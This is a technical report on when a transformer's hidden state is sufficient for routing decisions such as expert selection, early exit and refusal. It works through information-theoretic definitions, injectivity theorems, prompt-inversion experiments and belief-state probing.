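# When a Hidden State Can Stand In for the Input: Sufficiency as an Assumption Behind Routing in Neural Networks

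## What it means for a hidden state to be sufficient for a decision

In statistics, a summary of some data is sufficient for a question when nothing else in the data would help to answer it. A pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters about a measure can estimate support from the number who said yes and discard the order in which they replied. A similar condition matters inside a neural network, which turns its input into a long series of vectors. At many points, some mechanism uses one of those vectors to make a choice, such as which part of the network to run next or whether to refuse a request. The mechanism usually has no other access to the input, so if the vector has lost information that the choice should depend on, training the mechanism cannot recover it.

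Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence, it starts with a vector, called the embedding, that encodes the token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something, and adds the result back, producing a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the vector at a position into a probability for each possible next token.

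A hidden state is the vector that the network holds for one token position at one layer. The layer state is the set of hidden states for all positions at that layer. In Gaperon, the language model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a layer state of about four million numbers at each of the model's 32 layers.

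Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP). *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at a given position uses information from that position and all earlier ones, whereas the feed-forward part uses only the current position. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, and only the last position has access to the whole input, so people who want a single vector to represent a prompt usually take it from there. But that vector may not encode the whole input. Before the first layer, it encodes only the last token and its position, and what it encodes later depends on what attention has copied into it.

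### Decisions that read a hidden state

This report uses "router" broadly, to mean any rule that uses a representation to determine what happens next. The word comes from mixture-of-experts (MoE) networks, where a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The usual MoE router multiplies the hidden state by a small matrix to get one score per expert, then selects the experts with the highest scores.

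Other routers decide how much of the network to run. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (Qi, 2025) treats this decision as a stopping problem. Stopping at layer l earns a reward g(h_l) − c·l, where h_l is the current representation, g measures its quality and c is a penalty for each layer. The best rule is to stop at the first layer where this reward is at least as high as the expected value of continuing. Deciding whether to skip a single layer is a smaller version of the same problem.

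A router can also choose how to edit a hidden state. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that researchers interpret as standing for one property. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network to choose one of roughly 16,000 features for each token a language model generates, based on the hidden state at one layer. Their system then multiplies that feature's direction by a fixed coefficient and adds the result to the hidden state.

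The last kind of decision is whether to answer at all. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, some of which use its hidden states. A system can use these estimates to decide whether to abstain, ask the user to clarify or reason for longer. A safety filter that reads a hidden state and triggers a refusal likewise uses one vector to make a choice about the whole response.

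### The definition

Let X be the input, H a representation computed from it, and D the decision or other target of interest. H is sufficient for D when

I(D; X | H) = 0.

The quantity on the left is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about D, on average, once H is known. When it is zero, the input adds no information about D beyond what H provides.

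Because the network computes H from X, we can write the condition in two other ways. The first is that the probabilities of D given the full input equal the probabilities of D given H alone, for every input that can occur. The second is that I(D; H) = I(D; X). Processing the input can lose information about D but cannot add any, and H is sufficient when none is lost. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, tests for failure by looking for two inputs that produce the same representation but call for different predictions. Any rule that uses only the representation gives both inputs the same prediction, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

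The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher, and *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) traces how it changed. Fisher (1922) considered data drawn from a distribution with an unknown parameter. He called a statistic (any function of the data) sufficient if the distribution of the data, given the statistic's value, does not depend on the parameter. Andrei Kolmogorov (1942) gave the parameter a probability distribution, called a prior, and required the data and the parameter to be independent given the statistic for every prior. The weaker Bayesian version requires this independence under only one particular distribution and allows any random variable in place of the parameter. The definition above uses this version, which suits neural networks because a routing decision varies from input to input rather than being a fixed constant.

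Under the weaker condition, sufficiency depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the representation and the target. A hidden state that suffices for a refusal decision on ordinary chat may not suffice on prompts designed to mislead the model, even though the network and the decision are the same.

When the condition fails, the conditional mutual information measures by how much. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), which deals with text representations, calls this quantity the "content-sufficiency gap". It can be read as a loss if a predictor is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. Chedid, applying an earlier decomposition by Silva and colleagues, splits the predictor's excess loss into the information missing from the representation and the error of the rule that reads it. His example has two equally likely contexts. In one, the next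 token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1; in the other, these probabilities are reversed. If both contexts produce the same representation, the best available prediction is 50–50, and the missing information adds about 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits, to the loss per prediction. A badly trained rule that outputs 60–40 adds a further 0.020 nats, which is the only part that better training of the rule can remove.

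The definition ignores how hard it is to extract the information in H. The notion of usable information addresses this by counting only what a stated family of predictors can extract. The definition also rules out any loss of information, even one that would never change the choice. Decision-sufficiency is weaker and requires only that the best rule using H do as well as the best rule using full information.

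The input itself is sufficient for any target, so the interesting sufficient representations are the small ones. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so it carries no unnecessary detail. Rosas and colleagues describe how to build one by putting two inputs in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for the target, and keeping only the group's label.

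Chedid gives an example in which a sufficient state is much smaller than the input. Someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin shows A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. To predict the next toss, one needs only the number of As so far minus the number of Bs. After AAB the difference is 1, the odds are four to one that the first coin was picked, and the probability of another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. ABA and BAA give the same probability. The whole sequence is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal, because it records the order of the tosses, which doesn't affect the prediction.

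If the input fully determines a router's yes-or-no decision, the minimal sufficient representation is the decision itself, a single bit. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has ample room for that bit, so whether the state suffices usually depends on whether the network has kept the bit rather than on the state's capacity.

### Two bits, worked through

In the smallest useful example, the input X = (a, b) consists of two fair, independent random bits, and the representation H keeps a and drops b. The decision could equal a, or it could equal a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree.

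| a | b | H | Decision "a" | Decision "a XOR b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If D = a, then H determines the decision and leaves no uncertainty for X to reduce, so I(D; X | H) = 0. H is therefore sufficient for D, and it is also minimal.

When D = a XOR b, H carries no information about D. If H = 0, the input is (0,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, and D is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If H = 1, the two outcomes are reversed but still equally likely. One full bit of uncertainty about D therefore remains after reading H. Learning X removes all of it, so I(D; X | H) = 1 bit. D has only one bit of entropy to begin with, so I(D; H) = 0 while I(D; X) = 1 bit. The best rule that reads only H is right half the time, the same as a coin toss.

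H keeps half of the input, which is enough space to store the one-bit decision. A representation that stored a XOR b instead would be the same size, and it would be sufficient for the XOR decision but useless for the decision D = a. Whether a representation is good here therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

Sufficiency depends just as much on the distribution of inputs. If b happens to be 0 in every input, a XOR b equals a, and H becomes sufficient for both decisions. If b is 1 in a tenth of the inputs, independently of a, a rule that outputs a is right 90% of the time, and the missing information falls to about 0.47 bits. Someone who tested the router only on inputs with b = 0 would see a perfect score and have no warning of what happens when b varies.

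### Sufficient for which target?

Discussions of routing often run together three different targets for D.

The route taken is the choice the router actually makes. If the router reads only H, the route is a function of H, so H is sufficient for it by construction, however badly the router chooses. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues report an extreme case in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026). They attached a router and five experts to networks that forecast time series. In 7 of the 12 settings where part of the network kept training alongside the router, the router ended up sending every input to a single expert. The route was then constant, so the hidden state was sufficient for it, as any variable would have been, even one carrying no information about the input.

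The hidden state is no longer guaranteed to determine even the route taken when a router also uses a second source. The routers in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) add a score computed from the hidden state to one computed from a separate routing state. The paper measures the separate state's contribution by holding both vectors fixed, shrinking the routing state's term to zero in steps, and counting how often the two selected experts change.

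The best route is the choice that would give the lowest loss on the input at hand. Here sufficiency is a real claim about the world, and it can be false. The forecasting networks that Phan and colleagues studied begin by normalising each window of data: they subtract its mean M and divide by its scale Σ, which leaves only the shape S. Let E be the expert that some fixed rule would pick from the raw window. The information about E lost in normalisation is exactly

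I(X; E) − I(S; E) = I(M, Σ; E | S),

that is, whatever the mean and scale still add once one has the shape. If the right expert depends only on mean and scale, and the shape carries no trace of either, the loss is the entire uncertainty about E. With five equally common experts that comes to 2.3 bits. Hidden states computed from the shape cannot recover it. In practice the shape may leak something about the mean and scale, and then less goes missing. Phan and colleagues responded by giving the router the raw, unnormalised series while the experts went on reading the hidden states.

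Some definitions of the best route make the claim true again. In Qi's stopping problem, for example, the reward is a function of the current representation, so the representation must contain the information needed for the stopping rule. If we instead score the network against the correct answer, whether another layer is worth the extra computation depends on how likely each answer is given the input, and nothing in the set-up ensures that the representation retains those probabilities.

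The model's final output is another target. After the last layer, the next-token probabilities are a fixed function of the hidden state at the last position, so that hidden state is sufficient for them. It may not be sufficient for the token that actually comes next in the text, which is the target Chedid has in mind, and a model can be wrong because its last hidden state lacks something that was in the input. A whole response is a larger target. The model appends each new token to the text and runs again, and attention at every layer uses the hidden states of earlier positions. A single vector that determines the first word of a refusal therefore does not necessarily determine the sentences that follow.

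### Which object has to suffice?

The representation H can also stand for the whole layer state, one hidden state from that layer, or a few features selected from that hidden state. Each of the last two is a function of the one before it, so it cannot contain more information about any target than the one before it does.

In the two-bit example, suppose the input is two tokens, the first encoding a and the second encoding b. Before the first attention step, the hidden state at the last position holds only b and is useless for predicting a XOR b, while the layer state holds both bits and is sufficient. After attention has copied a to the last position, the hidden state there may be sufficient too. The statement "the network has the information at this layer" is true of the layer state throughout, but it would mislead anyone who built a router that reads the last position before attention has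 copied a.

Qi's argument that the best stopping rule needs only the current representation depends on this distinction. The argument works because each layer in his model computes its output only from the previous layer's output. In a transformer, this is true of the layer state but not of a single hidden state, because attention brings in information from other positions.

Selected features keep even less information, and the selection method matters. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a typical one. It compares each SAE feature's average activity on texts that show some behaviour with its average activity on neutral texts, then selects the features with the largest differences. It combines these into a direction for steering, which means editing a model's hidden states as it runs to change its behaviour. This may work well for steering, but it can miss features that are sufficient only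 in combination. Suppose one feature is active when a = 1, another is active when b = 1, and the behaviour appears when a XOR b = 1. Each feature is active in half of the texts with the behaviour and half of those without it. Both differences are zero, so the ranking gives no reason to pick either feature, even though the two together determine the behaviour.

Liang and colleagues make the related point that an estimate of a model's uncertainty can depend on whether it is based on the model's answers or its hidden state. In their example, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, gave repeated answers to a mathematics question that agreed with one another but were wrong. Comparing the meanings of the answers would have indicated almost no uncertainty, although the hidden state lay near a direction linked to uncertainty.

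There are nine combinations of target and object, and whether the object is sufficient for the target varies among them. The table covers a router that reads only the hidden state at the last position, in a middle layer of a standard transformer.

| Object | Route taken | Best route | Model's next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Sufficient by construction | Has to be shown case by case | Guaranteed only after the last layer |
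| Whole layer state | Sufficient by construction | Has to be shown, but at least as good as one hidden state | Sufficient by construction, since later layers read nothing else |
| A few selected features | Sufficient only if the router's choice depends on those features alone | Has to be shown, and at best as good as the hidden state | No guarantee |

Researchers can easily apply a result from one cell of this table to another without noticing. For example, an experimenter might predict a router's choices perfectly from hidden states, which is guaranteed to be possible, and wrongly conclude that the hidden state contains what a good choice requires. An analyst might show that a layer state determines the output and then wrongly assume the same of one vector or a dozen features.

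### An assumption that usually has no name

People who build routers seldom state that they are assuming sufficiency. In the standard MoE design, the router reads the hidden state because it is available, and Qi derives a rule that depends only on the current representation, citing the Markov property. Cho and colleagues are more explicit, noting that their feature-picking network has access to only part of the model's computation because it reads a single layer. They treat that layer's vector as a "practical sufficient statistic" because doing so worked in their experiments.

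There are three main views on whether it is safe to assume that a hidden state is sufficient for routing. The first is that the assumption always holds, because two different inputs practically never produce the same hidden state, so no information about the input is lost. The second is that it holds well enough, because training leads a network to keep the information its later decisions depend on, and whatever is missing makes little difference. The third is that it fails where it matters, because a hidden state can leave out the details that distinguish the best route from the others.

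## The case that a hidden state always suffices

There are two arguments that a hidden state is always sufficient. The first is that the router computes its choice from the hidden state alone, so the choice cannot depend on anything the hidden state lacks. This shows only that the hidden state is sufficient for the route taken. The second relies on a theorem that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state in a transformer, so a hidden state identifies the prompt it came from. Where the theorem applies, the hidden state is sufficient for every target, including the best route.

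### The argument from construction

A standard MoE router holds a matrix W with one row per expert. For a token with hidden state h, it computes

p = softmax(W h), R = the k experts with the largest entries in p.

Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, without changing their order. If four experts get the scores 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, and with k = 2 the token goes to the first two experts. The prompt enters this calculation only through h, so the route is a function of h, and I(R; X | h) = 0. Some routers add random noise to the scores during training so that tokens also go to other experts. Then h no longer determines the route, but it is still sufficient for it, because the noise is independent of the prompt.

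The same reasoning applies to everything that happens after a layer, as long as we take the whole layer state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, define a transformer language model as a chain of blocks, each of which turns one layer state into the next. If H_l is the layer state after block l, B_l is the block itself and U is the unembedding step, then

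next-token probabilities = U(last row of B_L(… B_{l+1}(H_l) …)).

Every later router takes as input a row of some later layer's state, so its choices are also functions of H_l. This holds for one pass through the network but not for a whole response, because attention in the next pass also uses the states of earlier positions in the layers below l.

In some routers, a token's own hidden state doesn't settle the route. Many MoE systems cap how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch, to spread the work evenly across processors. Suppose eight tokens choose among four experts, one each, and every expert accepts two. If three tokens score highest for the same expert, one of them must go elsewhere or skip the expert layer, and which one depends on the others. Some of the competing tokens may come from other people's prompts in the same batch. Unrelated prompts act like random noise, so h may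 remain sufficient without determining the route. Competing tokens from the same prompt are part of X, so X can then add information about the route that h lacks.

Expert-choice routing reverses the selection, so that each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number. Mixture-of-Depths applies a similar rule to whole blocks. Its router gives every token in the sequence a single score, sends the top-scoring ones through the block and lets the rest continue along the residual stream unchanged. If there is room for two tokens, a token with a score of 0.6 is selected when the others score 0.9 and 0.4, but not when they score 0.9 and 0.8. Attention doesn't include later tokens, so if the competing tokens come later in the text, the token's hidden state is the same in both cases and cannot determine whether the token is selected, though the layer state can. During generation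 the later tokens don't exist yet, so a model of this kind needs a substitute, such as a small predictor that estimates from the token's own hidden state whether it would have been selected.

Whatever a router reads is sufficient for the route it takes, even if the router's weights are random. A defender can use this fact to deal with these exceptions, but needs the theorem to say anything about good routing.

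### Distinct prompts, distinct vectors

The theorem, which Nikolaou and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, concerns a single vector: the hidden state at the last token position after the last layer. Call it r(s; θ), where s is the prompt and θ stands for all the network's weights. After any fixed number T of training steps, with probability one over the random starting weights,

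s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts up to the context limit. Mathematicians call a map with this property injective. An earlier result by Sutter and colleagues covered only the full layer state, and only in untrained networks.

The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The network must have a finite vocabulary and context length, vectors with at least four entries, and at least one attention head per block. Its starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must use gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the whole dataset or on batches. Every component must also be real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly near any point. Common activation functions such as GELU and SiLU qualify, but ReLU does not because it has a kink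 at zero.

The proof relies on the fact that an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a network with one weight θ maps one prompt to θ² and another to θ + 2, the two collide only when θ is 2 or −1, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on either value. In a real network, the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts is an analytic function of the weights. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that this distance isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the embeddings alone can separate them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of weights with no volume. There are finitely many prompts, so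 the union of these sets over all pairs also has no volume.

Training by gradient descent cannot move a whole region of weights onto the collision set. A gradient step sends θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This map is also analytic, and the determinant of its Jacobian, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume locally, is not zero everywhere. The determinant is therefore zero only on a set with no volume. Elsewhere the step can stretch or bend a region but cannot flatten it to zero volume, which moving it onto the collision set would require. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

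Routers usually sit in middle layers, so their designers need a result that covers those layers as well as the last. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to the last-token vector at each layer. For a given layer, either some pair of prompts gets the same vector whatever the weights are, or such collisions occur only on a set of weights with zero volume. Collisions are guaranteed before the first attention step, for example, because the last embedding encodes only the last token and its position. Von Strauss also covers Adam, a more common training method than plain gradient descent, but only in an idealised form with exact real numbers. The result excludes gradient clipping and low-precision training, both common in practice.

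There is a further gap for MoE networks, where routing matters most. The proof assumes blocks with a single feed-forward part and no top-k selection. Nikolaou and colleagues list the activation functions of 18 models, including MoE models such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, and find that all are analytic. But top-k selection is not analytic, because a tiny change in the weights can swap one expert for another and make the output jump. The gap looks repairable, because the network is analytic again if we fix which tokens go to which experts. There are finitely many such assignments, so one could run the argument separately for each.

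Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, Python code and a mixed corpus called the Pile, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about five billion. They found no collisions at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

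Even these searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts. In Gemma3-1B, single-token prompts alone form more than 34 billion pairs. For untested prompts, the case depends on the theorem and on how closely real training matches its assumptions.

### Recovering the prompt

If each prompt has its own hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT to do this. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer.

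SIPIT recovers the prompt from left to right. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It then fixes that token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on to the end. It uses a gradient calculation to choose which candidates to try first. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, the search takes at most T × |V| tests. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, that is about a million tests, compared with roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. Recovery still works with inexact observed vectors if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidates.

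SIPIT recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. In those tests it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per position on average.

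*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search method, which made more mistakes. It also worked through the input to GPT-2 Small one position at a time, using the last layer's hidden states. At each position, the method adjusted an artificial embedding until the model produced nearly the right hidden state, then looked for the closest real tokens. With up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts.

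Their errors don't indicate that the hidden states lacked information. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the two settings recovered 73% and 96%, while SIPIT recovered all of them. SIPIT also took only 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 and 30.6 for the two settings. Most failures involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others, so a small error in the artificial embedding was enough to select a neighbour. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover. Failed recoveries could also be detected from the hidden states, because running the wrong token through the model produced a visible mismatch, which grew as later positions built on the mistake.

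Both methods recover the input from the hidden states at every position, while most routers get only one hidden state. The theorem applies to a single vector, and Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work.

### Sufficient for every decision, at every layer

Injectivity implies sufficiency. If h identifies X, then anyone with unlimited means of decoding h can recover X from it. Given h, X therefore adds no information about any decision D, so I(D; X | h) = 0. Chedid's test for failure relies on finding two inputs with the same representation, and injectivity means there are none.

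In the two-bit example, H dropped b. Under the theorem, a transformer's hidden state would be more like H = a + 0.001b, which takes the values 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001 for the four inputs. A rule that can tell these values apart can compute a XOR b perfectly.

This inference is valid, but it is too general to guide the design of a router. It applies to the second layer as much as to the thirtieth, so both are sufficient for refusing a request, choosing an expert or solving a mathematics problem stated in the prompt. It also applies to a network with random weights, because the theorem does not depend on training. Sufficiency therefore gives no reason to choose one layer over another or a trained network over an untrained one, and it cannot explain why a router works well at layer 20 and badly at layer 5.

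Defenders can reply that they value sufficiency for ruling out missing information as the cause of failure, not for ranking layers. If a router chooses badly, the cause must be the rule that reads the hidden state, and better rules are possible. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude the same about probes, writing that if these fail, "it is not because the information is missing".

In one of their experiments, they appended the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to 10,000 random Wikipedia passages. The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, so a network could discard the passage and still predict the word. Yet all 10,000 last-token vectors were distinct. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 0.046 apart after the first layer and 6.227 apart after the last. This supports the claim that hidden states keep more information than the next prediction requires. It also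 means that they are far from minimal, so a router has to pick out the few details it needs from many irrelevant ones.

The word "always" is too strong even if we grant the theorem. The forecasting networks that Phan and colleagues studied take real numbers as input and normalise away their mean and scale. Infinitely many inputs therefore share the same representation, and a theorem about finite sets of text prompts doesn't apply to them. In a text model, the hidden state at position t identifies the text up to t but not what follows, so it cannot determine a Mixture-of-Depths choice that depends on later tokens. Even a hidden state that identifies the whole prompt doesn't determine by itself what the network does next, because later layers also read the other positions.

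### Rounding, near-collisions and cost

The theorem treats hidden states as vectors of exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, and the model accepts prompts more than 30 times that long. Some prompts must therefore share a hidden state, whatever the weights are.

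Most of these prompts are gibberish, and defenders can fairly object that nobody needs to route them. Ordinary text is more predictable. If it carries about three bits per token, the limit rises to about 22,000 tokens, which is still well within the model's range. The layer state avoids the problem because each extra token adds another 65,536 bits of storage. The counting argument therefore limits only the claim about a single vector. Even there, it doesn't show that the colliding prompts call for different decisions, so the router might not need the lost information.

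Vectors can also be distinct but so close that noise or rounding hides the difference. In the two-bit example, rounding a + 0.001b to two decimal places removes b, so the hidden state is again useless for XOR. Von Strauss tested rounding in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, so the hidden states could still take many more values.

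The two papers' results on long prompts also seem to conflict, but both can be true. Nikolaou and colleagues report that in GPT-2 Small the minimum distance between vectors rises quickly with prompt length and then levels off. Von Strauss divides the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ, and finds that for the hardest pairs this ratio shrinks as prompts get longer. The ratio can shrink without the vectors moving closer together, because longer prompts can differ in more tokens while the distance between their vectors stays about the same. Von Strauss also finds that much of the growth in distance from layer to layer comes from the vectors getting longer. After rescaling, the separation is roughly stable across layers, so the rise from 0.001 to 0.620 in Llama-3.1-8B is weak evidence that later layers distinguish prompts better.

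Defenders also have a reasonable answer to near-collisions. When Nikolaou and colleagues inspected the pairs of prompts with the closest hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they found nearly identical pieces of code, most of which differed only in blank lines at the end. A router would rarely need to treat these differently. But the prompts were a random sample of ordinary text and code, not chosen so that a small edit would change the right decision. The result is therefore little evidence about cases such as a long contract in which one added "not" reverses the meaning.

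The computation needed to extract the information is a more serious difficulty. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, accepts that distinct inputs almost always give distinct vectors on any finite dataset, but counts a model as invertible only if the inverse can be found with a feasible amount of computation, which Badger set at about 96 hours on a V100, an older AI processor. Badger froze a small transformer trained to predict the next token, then trained a second network to reconstruct inputs of up to 512 tokens from the last position's vector alone. The second network identified 5.01% of the tokens, compared with 4.67% when the transformer had random weights, so training on next-token prediction had made the input barely easier to recover.

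The low score could reflect a weak decoder. To test this, Badger repeated the procedure with a transformer trained to reproduce its input. The new decoder identified 33.5% of the tokens, compared with 43.3% for the decoder trained together with that transformer. The method therefore underestimates what a vector contains, but by far too little to explain the low score. A vector of the same size can hold the input in a much more accessible form than next-token training produces.

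None of this contradicts the theorem, and defenders can point out that the definition of sufficiency doesn't limit how much computation it takes to use the hidden state. They can add that a router doesn't need to reconstruct 512 tokens to choose among eight experts, so failure to recover the text doesn't imply poor routing. But the usual router has only one matrix multiplication to extract what it needs. Injectivity guarantees that some function of the hidden state gives the best route, but not that the router can compute it.

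## The case that training makes the hidden state a good enough summary

The second view is about trained networks rather than nearly all networks. A language model that loses information it needs will predict text badly, and training adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. A trained network should therefore keep most of what its predictions depend on, in a form its later layers can use. On this view, sufficiency is approximate, and researchers can measure how close the approximation is. Unlike injectivity, this view can also explain why training and the choice of layer might matter for routing.

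### What next-token training rewards

Chedid calls a representation of the text so far predictively sufficient when also having the full text would not improve the prediction of the next token. The representation has to distinguish contexts with different next-token probabilities, but it can be the same for contexts with the same probabilities. For example, "2 + 3 =" and "1 + 4 =" can share a representation if their next-token probabilities are the same, but "2 + 4 =" needs a different one.

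Training minimizes a language model's cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) restates the standard result that the predictor with the lowest possible average cross-entropy outputs the true next-token probabilities given the context. The model computes its output from the final hidden state at the last position, so that state would be predictively sufficient in a model that reached this optimum.

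Real models don't reach the best achievable loss, but their excess loss limits how much information the hidden state can be missing. Chedid's decomposition splits a predictor's excess loss into the information missing from its representation and the error of the rule that reads the representation, and neither part can be negative. If a model's loss is 0.02 nats per token above the best achievable loss, its final hidden state lacks at most 0.02 nats of information about the next token. Nobody knows the best achievable loss for natural text, so the most precise evidence comes from small models trained on artificial data.

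The same limit applies to the full state of every earlier layer, because later layers read nothing else, but not to a single hidden state in a middle layer. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a router reading one position at layer 10 has enough information.

Whether a small gap is acceptable depends on how much it worsens routing decisions. Suppose a router's choice earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on some outcome D, and the hidden state lacks ε nats of the input's information about D. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on the distance between two probability distributions, implies that the best rule reading the hidden state earns at most √(2ε) less on average than the best rule reading the full input. With ε = 0.0001 the loss is at most 0.014, which few designers would worry about. With ε = 0.02 the bound is 0.2, although the actual loss may be much smaller. The bound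 applies only if D is the outcome that determines which route is best. A small gap in information about the next token does not guarantee a small gap in information about whether the model will solve a problem 300 tokens later.

The architecture alone does not keep the gap small, so training has to produce vectors whose averages preserve what later steps need. Attention adds a weighted average of vectors from different positions, and Chedid shows that such an average can preserve everything or lose something essential. Suppose each vector lists the next-token probabilities under one hypothesis about the text, and the weights are the probabilities of the hypotheses. Averaging (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weights 0.75 and 0.25 then gives the correct prediction, (0.65, 0.15, 0.20). But if the two vectors are the single numbers −1 and 1, with equal weights, their average is 0, and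 a later step cannot compute the average of their squares, which is 1, from that 0 alone.

The training objective also does little to encourage removing information that prediction doesn't need. The information bottleneck, a method for learning compressed representations, rewards information about the target and penalises information about the input, whereas ordinary next-token training has only the reward. We should therefore expect trained hidden states to hold more than the next prediction requires, and a router might benefit from the extra information.

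### Belief states

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that several fields independently arrived at the idea of the smallest summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future. In reinforcement learning, this summary is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible condition of the world, given everything observed so far.

The usual test case is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among a few states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, which we can call source states to distinguish them from a network's hidden states.

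Suppose a source has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It emits the letter of its state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no idea which state the source is in and sees an A should assign probability 0.85 to state A. If the next letter is B, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. If B had come first and A second, the first two numbers would be swapped. Letter counts were enough for Chedid's biased coins, but they are not enough here because the order matters. The three probabilities are enough, since an observer who has them can't improve any prediction about the future by also knowing the sequence of letters.

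Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for these probabilities inside a transformer trained only to predict the next token of such a process, called Mess3. Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences of Mess3 form a fractal. A linear projection of the network's final residual stream closely reproduced this fractal, even though the training data contained only tokens. The network was small, with four layers and 64 numbers per hidden state, according to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which reused it.

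The result shows that the hidden states contained the beliefs, but a later experiment casts doubt on how much training contributed to results like this. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), linear probes recovered the exact beliefs from trained transformers with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.925 on easy processes, 0.849 on medium ones and 0.777 on hard ones. The trained networks had no reliable advantage over an untrained transformer. A baseline that used only the last four tokens did as well or better on another measure of how accurate the recovered beliefs were. Recent tokens reveal much of the belief in these processes, and even random weights can preserve them well enough for a probe to use.

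The prediction losses from the same experiment are better evidence for sufficiency. On average, the 15 trained networks came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible predictor. This limits how much information about the next token their final hidden states could be missing, whereas an untrained network has no such guarantee.

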